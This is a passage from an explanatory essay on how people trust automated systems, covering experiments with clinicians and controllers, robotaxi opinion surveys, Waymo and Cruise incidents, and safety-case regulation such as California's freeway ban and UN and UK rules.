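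*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the MAHALO project, a later study of two ways to make advice from machine learning acceptable to controllers. The software can match the controller's own strategy, or it can be transparent about its solution. Matching advice may need less explanation, since controllers already know why they would follow it. Advice that is both unfamiliar and unexplained is likely to be the hardest to accept, even if it is the most accurate.

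Software that only recommended what the controller would have done anyway could save time and catch lapses of attention, but it could not improve on the controller's judgement. The most valuable advice differs from what the controller would have done, but controllers accept such advice less readily.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Doctors can usually spend minutes rather than seconds on a machine's advice, so explanations have a better chance to help. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an experiment with 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right 73 percent of the time.

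Some of the AI advice came from an ordinary model and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as rating pneumonia likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map that explained the advice by marking the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
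| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps made little difference, although they could highlight parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis and should therefore have exposed the bias. The improvement of about 2 points with the biased model was not statistically significant.

Biased advice hurt clinicians' performance much more than ordinary advice helped it. Clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about 20 percent of the advice had been biased. With explanations, that threshold rises to about 33 percent, but chance could account for much of the difference. The clinicians were also working from written cases, and with a real patient they could have ordered another test.

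Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In another 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 45 percent.

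Training may not stop doctors from being misled by bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

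In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health workers worried about AI that is confidently wrong. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually leave signs, such as a missing examination or an uncertain voice, while an AI gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

Differences in situation, more than in character, probably explain why doctors in these experiments followed bad advice while many pilots ignore good advice. A pilot often has strong reasons to doubt the order, such as a clear view of the other aircraft and a memory of many needless alerts. A doctor looking at an ambiguous X-ray has no such reasons, and the AI's answer may be the clearest evidence available.

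### What a passenger lacks

Training, procedure and familiarity prepare pilots before an emergency, while there is time to learn. A pilot who has practised an unannounced alert in a simulator knows what the order sounds like and what to do next. This preparation gives the pilot good reason to follow a particular order without knowing whether it is correct.

Pilots do get explanations of the system as a whole. Regulators publish booklets on how TCAS and ACAS X work and what their limits are, much as Vredenburgh thinks institutions should explain their rules. Aircraft also broadcast a record of every resolution advisory, and Katz and colleagues describe how agencies collect these records and use them to correct the software, the procedures or the training. A pilot may never learn why a particular alert sounded, but can expect someone to investigate alerts that keep going wrong.

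Robotaxi passengers have no useful manual and no drills, and the car's first emergency stop usually comes without warning. They don't need a rule about whom to obey, because the car brakes by itself. This removes the pilots' main problem, since nobody can cancel a correct stop by disagreeing with it, but nobody in the car can prevent a wrong one either.

Familiarity is the one advantage that passengers can gain by themselves, and they will gain it faster if the car drives predictably. It helps most with ordinary manoeuvres. A regular rider soon learns how the car treats a yellow light, but may go years between emergency stops, and by then the software will have changed many times. Airlines rehearse rare events in simulators, and a robotaxi company could do something similar by showing new riders a recording of a justified stop, including what the sensors had detected. It would also have to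 show them a mistaken stop to calibrate their trust.

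## Robotaxi riders, pedestrians and public opinion

Few Americans have had a chance to get used to robotaxis. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 5 percent had ridden in a driverless car and 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable doing so (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5 percent of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

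Waymo can provide half a million rides a week despite these figures because a taxi service needs only a minority of willing customers. In the Pew survey, 7 percent of adults, or about 18 million people, said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car. If each took one ride a month, they would take more than 4 million rides a week, about eight times Waymo's total. Most of them probably live in places without robotaxis, so ridership could grow for years as the service reaches new cities, even if public opinion doesn't change.

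### Fear since 2016

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has been asking drivers about self-driving cars since 2016.

| AAA survey | Drivers who were afraid |
|---|---|
| 2016 and early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Augusta Free Press reported early on that three-quarters of U.S. drivers were afraid of self-driving cars. Fear fell in late 2017, and *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year before. After fatal crashes in March 2018, the share of drivers who were afraid rose back to 73 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The crashes seem to have reversed the recent drop in fear without pushing it above its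 earlier level.

The 2023 jump in fear is harder to explain. Automotive Fleet quotes Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, who had not expected "such a dramatic decline in trust". A famous crash is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jump in fear. The best-known robotaxi crash of 2023 happened in October, after that year's survey, and CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) shows that fear did not rise again the following year.

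In 2025, according to InsideEVs, 61 percent of drivers were afraid, 26 percent were unsure and 13 percent would trust a self-driving car. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a sample of 888 people and a margin of error of 4.4 points. The difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of error of about 6 points (4.4 × √2), so chance could explain the fall in the share of fearful drivers from 66 to 61 percent, but not the earlier rise from 55 to 68 percent.

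The 2018 report describes drivers as "too afraid to ride", while reports from other years mostly call them "afraid". This difference also matters because people can be afraid of riding and still ride. In 2025, according to eDriving, 53 percent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, a smaller share than were afraid.

### Polls that move in different directions

People have not simply become warier of automation. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell over those years, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. Other polls point in several directions:

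| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Roads would be safest with only driverless cars (Gallup) | 18% (2018) | 13% (2025) |
| Would own or lease a driverless car (Gallup) | 19% (2018) | 19% (2025) |
| Driverless cars will be common within five years (Gallup) | 19% (2018) | 31% (2025) |
| Confidence index out of 100 (JD Power) | 39 (2024) | 39 (2026) |
| Enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars (YouGov) | 25% (September 2025) | 32% (May 2026) |

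The Gallup figures come from James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. The last row compares YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) with *Driverless Cars* (2026), and a rise of 7 points is more than chance would usually produce. Someone can expect driverless cars soon and be enthusiastic about the engineering but still not want to ride in one.

JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners. The share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2026, but confidence did not change. This is not very surprising, since people can learn what the term means without learning how well the cars drive.

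Opinion of a company can worsen while more people become open to using its service. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found in October 2026 that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined while consideration, or openness to using it, had grown faster. In an invented example, the number of people out of 100 who dislike Waymo rises from 15 to 25, and the number who would consider a ride rises from 8 to 12. The two groups could be entirely separate, with Waymo losing goodwill among people who were never going to ride. They could also overlap, if some people resent the company for blocking a street or replacing a driver but would still consider riding.

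### Children, price and jobs

People trust driverless cars less when more is at stake. In the JD Power survey, 54 percent of respondents had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31 percent had high trust in one to transport children. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which about 30 percent of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent elsewhere. Parents may be reluctant even if they think a crash is unlikely, because a child alone in a stalled car would have more trouble getting help than an adult.

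Britons were the most wary of driverless cars in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, with 73 percent uneasy about them. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults in October 2025 to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 85 percent preferred one with a human driver and 6 percent a driverless one.

In practice, though, robotaxis and ordinary taxis rarely cost the same. One Chinese rider paid seven or eight yuan for a robotaxi trip that would have cost about 30 in an ordinary taxi. Low prices were among the main reasons people first tried a robotaxi, so a preference stated at equal prices may change when the robotaxi is three-quarters cheaper, and may return when the discount ends.

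People also object to robotaxis for reasons other than safety. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American survey from March 2026 in which 53 percent of people were unwilling to use robotaxis, and 42 percent would still refuse if the cars were completely safe. Some of that 42 percent may have doubted that the cars could be completely safe. But a better crash record, or a better explanation of why a car braked, would not address the concerns of people who object because taxi drivers could lose their jobs.

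### What riders notice

The most detailed account of riding in a robotaxi comes from China, where the largest service, Apollo Go, had given 17 million rides by November 2025. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries.

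The riders couldn't inspect the software, so they judged its safety by how the car drove, but they disagreed about what good driving looked like. One woman found the slow driving reassuring after her experience with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. Others disliked this caution because cars cut in front of the robotaxi and made it brake hard. A man who expected the robotaxi to be well behaved was shocked when it suddenly cut in.

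Deng and He conclude that counterintuitive decisions can increase distrust and anxiety even when they are reasonable from the system's point of view. One rider described two robotaxis that met at a turn and sat facing each other for ten or twenty minutes, while the screen kept repeating that there was a car ahead. The message was presumably true but did not explain why neither car moved. Another rider had heard the car announce that "the traffic situation is a bit complex" so often that she no longer found it informative.

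Most of the riders wanted explanations for unusual events such as emergency braking or a long stop. A few also wanted them for lane changes and acceleration. Similarly, Hamid and colleagues found a preference for comments on important events over minor ones.

One of the researchers was riding in a robotaxi when it began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not find an emergency button. Eventually the researcher noticed a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote operator stopped the car. Nobody explained the incident afterwards, so the researcher could not tell whether the car had malfunctioned or had slowed for a good reason.

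Deng and He learned from the interviews what bothered riders, but they did not measure how much any one manoeuvre changed riders' trust. The sample was young and recruited partly through social media, and 12 of the 18 riders had taken five rides or fewer.

Some of the women interviewed felt safer because there was no driver who might lose his temper late at night. But in the American survey that Kothari reports, 56 percent of women in areas Waymo serves, and 69 percent elsewhere, were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver.

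### Passengers who cannot see the road

A blind passenger has to trust any driver without being able to check the road. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind or low-vision people, in groups of up to three, on a drive in a van that stood in for a driverless car. A human drove but did not speak to them. The participants started with high "faith" in automated vehicles but needed information during the ride to develop trust, and they preferred to get it by voice.

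Their faith may have come from already depending on drivers whose decisions they couldn't check, since nearly all of them usually travelled by bus or were driven by a partner, relative or support worker. They also had more to gain than most people, because none of them held a driving licence. But before the ride they had listened to a promotional video about Waymo, which may have raised their expectations.

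Information during the ride matters more to blind passengers than to sighted ones because far more of the car's decisions puzzle them. When the car stops for someone on a crossing, a sighted passenger immediately sees why, but a blind passenger can't tell that stop from one the car made by mistake for a shadow.

### Whether riding builds trust

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them than people who have not. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. About 72 percent of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders and 5 percent of non-riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

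It is tempting to conclude that a ride makes people comfortable, but comfortable people are also more likely to take a ride. Seven percent of Batur and Pendyala's respondents had ridden, so their percentages translate into these numbers:

| Out of 1,000 adults | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable riding alone | 50 | 195 |
| Not comfortable | 20 | 735 |

Self-selection could account for the entire gap. If riding never changed anyone's mind, then 50 of the 245 comfortable people (20 percent) chose to ride, as did 20 of the 755 uncomfortable ones (2.6 percent). Comfortable people would only have to be about eight times as likely to try a driverless car. That is quite possible, since people aged 25 to 44 were nearly 12 times as likely to have ridden as people over 65, and people with graduate degrees were about six times as likely as those with some college education.

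Estimates of how many people have ridden in a driverless car are also doubtful. In October 2025, Gallup found that 10 percent of adults said they had, twice the share Pew found four months later. Ten percent is about 26 million people, and Waymo would need a year to give that many rides at half a million a week. Some respondents may have been thinking of a Tesla with a person at the wheel.

Comparing places instead of people avoids part of the problem, because few people choose where to live based on robotaxi service. In the survey Kothari reports, 52 percent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. If the share of riders in other Waymo cities is close to the 5 percent in Los Angeles County, rides alone can't explain much of that gap. Seeing the cars every day or hearing about them from friends might explain it. But Waymo chose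 its cities, and people in San Francisco or Austin may have been keener on new technology before the cars arrived.

A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group and later survey everyone, including those who declined. The two halves would start out equally willing to ride, so a later difference in comfort would have to come from the offer.

Riding could make people more comfortable despite the flat national polls. Even if every comfortable rider in the table had been uncomfortable before the first ride, the national share of comfortable people would have risen by only 5 points.

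Repeat riders give more direct evidence of change, though this evidence has a similar weakness. A man who had taken more than 100 rides told Deng and He that he had worried at first about the car losing power or signal, and relaxed when neither happened. People who have a bad early ride are unlikely to take a hundred more, so the most experienced riders probably include few of them.

His reasoning was sound for the faults he mentioned, since a car that often lost power would probably have done so within 100 rides, but it doesn't work for serious crashes. The benchmark rate for human drivers in Waymo's areas is about one serious crash every 4.7 million miles. A car ten times as dangerous would have one every 470,000 miles, and a passenger who took 100 five-mile rides in it would have a 99.9 percent chance of never being in one. Comfort gained this way is therefore a poor guide to the car's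 safety in rare emergencies, which worry many people. In the JD Power survey, 58 percent of vehicle owners were concerned about emergency handling. In a June 2026 survey for the London Assembly, the most common concern, at 48 percent, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations.

Riding also doesn't seem to make people less interested in control. About three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and a similar share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Riders and non-riders were equally likely to hold these views.

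### People outside the car

Pedestrians and cyclists encounter robotaxis whether or not they want to. Only 22 percent of Batur and Pendyala's respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car, and 25 percent riding alone in one. A passenger can look at the screen and call for help, while a pedestrian usually has only the car's movements to go by.

Yet about one in five respondents would step into the road more readily if the approaching car had no human driver. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to feel this way. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians partly justifies their confidence. But even if it brakes instantly, a car travelling at 30 mph needs more than 40 feet to stop on a dry road, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps out 30 feet ahead and relies on it to stop.

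## Robotaxi failures and what followed them

Surveys and experiments mostly record how people react to failures they imagine or watch on a screen. Real failures show how a fault arose and what the company, the regulators and the public did next. These cases are poor evidence of how often cars fail, because most of the ones people hear about involved an injury, a blocked street or a popular video. It is also hard to tell from a case what changed people's trust, since other things may have been affecting it at the same time.

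### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A supervising driver sat at the wheel but was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each switch the software ignored her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep the car from stopping for false alarms, and that delay applied in this crash.

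After its crash, Uber suspended its road tests, and Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state. Fear rose in AAA's survey that spring, but a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in the same month as Uber's crash, so the survey can't isolate the effect of Uber's crash.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still ran her over before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her injuries. The software had registered the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after one, which is sensible after most collisions.

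When Cruise staff met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, they did not mention the dragging. The DMV said the video it saw ended before that point, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise reported later that staff had tried to play all of it over a bad internet connection. Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal officials, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

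Engineers could correct the rule about pulling over with a software update, but that would not resolve the doubt about Cruise's honesty. Such doubt is especially damaging for an opaque system because people who can't inspect how a car makes its decisions depend on the company for the recordings, logs and mileage data that might reveal a fault.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Many Waymo cars stopped at the dark junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic, but nobody was hurt.

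Waymo explained the cause within days. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes request that a person confirm it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars sent requests at once that the human agents fell behind.

A small shortage of agents can cause long delays. If the agents can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 120, 600 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a car that sends a new one will wait six minutes. The driver stuck behind it can't tell whether it is waiting for an answer or has broken down. Each car is being reasonably cautious when it sends a request, and a test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

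Waymo paused its service during the outage and promised an update that would give its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, said it was looking into the incident. Videos of the stranded cars stayed in circulation, and nearly a year later *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentioned them alongside videos of traffic violations and of cars stuck at railway crossings.

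### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. The cause was clear, since a tall SUV had hidden the child until the last moment. Waymo published the car's speeds and said it hit the child at under 6 mph. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

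The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and the NTSB both opened investigations. NHTSA wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at that hour. Waymo's comparison doesn't answer that question, because it concerns a driver's reaction time, and a careful driver might also have been going more slowly.

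A small difference in speed could have prevented the collision. For a car that brakes at a constant rate,

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

With a starting speed of 17 mph and an impact speed of 6 mph, the last term is 289 − 36 = 253. Its square root is just under 16, so a car braking equally hard over the same distance from that speed in mph would have stopped before reaching the child. The calculation is rough because Waymo's speeds are approximate and the child was moving too. Still, the car may have both reacted faster than any person could and approached slightly too fast. A passenger would have noticed the hard braking but probably not the extra 1 mph.

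### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA that December, describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while it was still signalling. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. The cars may have treated a bus as a vehicle they should make way for, but that would only partly explain what they did.

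All the affected cars had received new software by the time Waymo filed the recall. But the violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the query covers nearly 3,000 cars and that most of the violations came after the update.

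The update may still have helped. Suppose a fleet commits 20 violations in the three school months before an update and 30 in the nine school months after it. Most of the violations come after the update, but the monthly rate has halved, from 6.7 to 3.3. If the fleet has also grown, the rate per car has fallen further. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year according to estimates based on bus drivers' counts. But Waymo had presented the update as the remedy for a safety defect, so NHTSA had good reason to check it even if the cars were already better than human drivers.

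Another recall, in November 2026, involved a similar fault. Claims Journal describes a Waymo car that followed an officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. With both the buses and the officer, the car responded correctly at first but stopped responding too soon. The two faults may have different causes, but testers who knew about the first would have had reason to look for the second.

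### The California freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway sections that road crews had closed. Sunil (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, reports at least 13 such entries, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" in a car that drove through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

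Waymo's safety committee had begun reviewing the April events on 20 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026). The company still offered freeway rides until the incidents in San Francisco, then paused them in every city that had them. It filed a recall in June, which covered 3,871 vehicles according to NHTSA (2026). A recall listing, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), describes a 16 June update meant to make the cars avoid closed zones and detect whether they were already in one. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

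The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the next recall's count of eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries into closed lanes or work zones | At least 13 | 11 |
| When they happened | April and May | 1 October to 9 November |
| Vehicles in the recall | 3,871 | 4,488 |
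| Remedy | Software update from 16 June | None ready by 30 November |

The autumn total was nearly as high as the spring total, even though the cars had received an update in between. Incursions per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo's fleet had grown, but the figures do not include the freeway mileage needed to calculate that rate. Even if the rate fell sharply, road crews still faced about two incursions a week.

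Two incidents triggered Waymo's ban from California freeways. The DMV said that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly used the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. Most human drivers would guess what the police were doing even if they had never seen a traffic break.

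That same day, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. When several cars with the same software make the same mistake in one place, bad luck is an unlikely cause.

Waymo could describe the fault but had trouble fixing it. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This description covers which tasks the cars failed at, but not why a car that can detect feet under a bus would drive past a row of cones. The failed updates could mean that the engineers understood the causes but found them hard to correct, or that they corrected one cause and missed another.

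On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that this had happened despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

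Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Waymo then stressed that the events on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with 24 or more entries in eight months.

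Waymo filed the new freeway recall on 19 November. By the end of the month it still had no software remedy, so it continued to keep its cars off freeways as an interim measure.

It is too early to say how the ban has affected public trust. The spring incidents might have contributed to the decline in Americans' impression of Waymo that YouGov found in October, before the ban. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks part of the problem is that passengers expect the cars to work perfectly. He argued in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that companies would earn more trust by being open about the cars' limits and about the people who help them remotely. The simulator experiment by Kraus and colleagues supports this, since drivers who knew a system's limits in advance did not lose trust in the same way when it malfunctioned.

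### Overreaction or a reasonable response

The ban can be read as the DMV punishing a visible error by a fleet that is safer than the drivers it replaces. Waymo has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of the autumn entries hurt anyone. Human drivers make deadly mistakes at road works, and crashes there kill roughly 900 Americans a year. The DMV acted days after an embarrassing video spread online, and it gave no public estimate of how dangerous the robotaxis were compared with ordinary traffic. If some passengers now take a human-driven car on the freeway instead, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents.

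This argument needs evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, but the company's published comparison excludes freeways. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will behave when it reaches a closed lane at 65 mph. Even a good overall freeway record could hide a serious danger at road works, where the people most at risk are workers on foot who gain nothing from the ride.

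The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. After 11 entries without one, the chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as 24 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. The true chance may be far lower, but at the autumn rate of about 100 entries a year, even a 1 percent chance would mean about one collision a year. Waymo acknowledged in its report on the spring events, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that driving at speed through a freeway construction zone makes collisions more likely.

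The record better supports the other reading, that the DMV responded reasonably to a fault Waymo had failed to fix. Waymo had paused, updated its software and returned, but its cars then did the same thing again, and once more after another update. The order covered only freeways, so Waymo could still give rides on other streets, whereas Cruise lost its driverless permits altogether. California's regulators had not been hostile to Waymo in general, either. In August the state's utilities regulator had approved its expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

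The video may still have influenced the timing of the ban. It appeared after the incident on 6 November, the last known entries came on 9 November and the ban followed on 11 November. This sequence is consistent with the DMV reacting to the publicity, the repeated fault or both. A better test would be whether the DMV acts as quickly on a repeated fault that nobody has filmed.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet. The DMV's public conditions do not mention explaining how the software decides, and the DMV has not published a pass mark or a timetable. By the same reasoning as for fatal crashes, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they enter fewer than one in a thousand.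 Simulation and supervised driving could supply many of those closures, provided they include whatever misled the cars in November. Waymo's engineers can't be sure of that unless they know what it was.

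## Laws and design rules that stand in for an explanation

Most vehicle law, like California's conditions for ending Waymo's freeway ban, concerns what cars can do, not whether anyone can explain how they do it. Regulators want evidence that a system is safe enough and records they can examine when it fails. Engineers can also design a system to surprise people less often, so fewer of its decisions need explaining.

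### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors break a broad claim, such as "this robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk in San Francisco", into narrower claims that someone can check. An invented entry about dark traffic lights, which stranded many Waymo cars in December 2025, might look like this:

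| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A power cut will not make the fleet dangerous or leave it blocking junctions |
| Argument | Each car treats a dark light as a four-way stop and requests help if unsure, and there are enough human agents to answer |
| Evidence | Track tests, simulated dark junctions, logs of past crossings, and agents' response times on normal days |

The claim covers a citywide power cut, but the evidence about the agents comes from normal days, a weakness that a reviewer could find without knowing anything about neural networks. The company would have to test how the agents cope when hundreds of cars send requests at once, or limit the claim to small outages. Nobody has to explain how the car recognises an unlit traffic light, because tests can measure how often it does.

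However, a safety case can omit hazards that the people preparing it didn't think of or look for. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had omitted the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type with some 30 years of service was safe anyway. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on the people who try to find fault with it, and the company has to revise it when an incident contradicts one of its claims.

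### What vehicle laws require

The United Nations' new rules center on the safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks such rules, the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the drafts set no single performance figure.

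The general standard in the UN rules is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In June, UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the British government expects early 2027. The later date is more likely for the binding regulation, since countries normally have six months to object. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

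The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), says this is a higher standard than the average driver, which partly answers critics who think the average driver is too low a benchmark. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted an even higher standard, but companies replied that nobody had defined one that could be measured.

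The draft principles contain no numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government argues that British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results, and Kalra and Paddock's calculation of the miles needed supports this. It also argues that crash figures arrive only after officials have decided whether to authorise a vehicle. Officials will therefore judge how a vehicle behaves, for example how it anticipates hazards and responds to other road users. Britain's driving-test agency has already helped adapt the framework its examiners use to automated vehicles.

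Counterintuitive decisions are hard to judge from behaviour alone. An examiner who watched a Waymo car slow down and swing wide of a stopped bus might mark it down for hesitation, even though the car had detected feet on the far side of the bus. The examiner would need the car's sensor log to mark it fairly.

Two of the ten draft principles deal with problems that a low average crash rate can hide. Under one, officials would consider whether a vehicle avoids disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would help the wheelchair users in the earlier hypothetical city. The other concerns whether the vehicle behaves predictably. Respondents had also suggested a principle on explainability, but the government left it out, saying that other parts of the system could deal with explainability better.

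The British scheme is not yet running. The consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the principles should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

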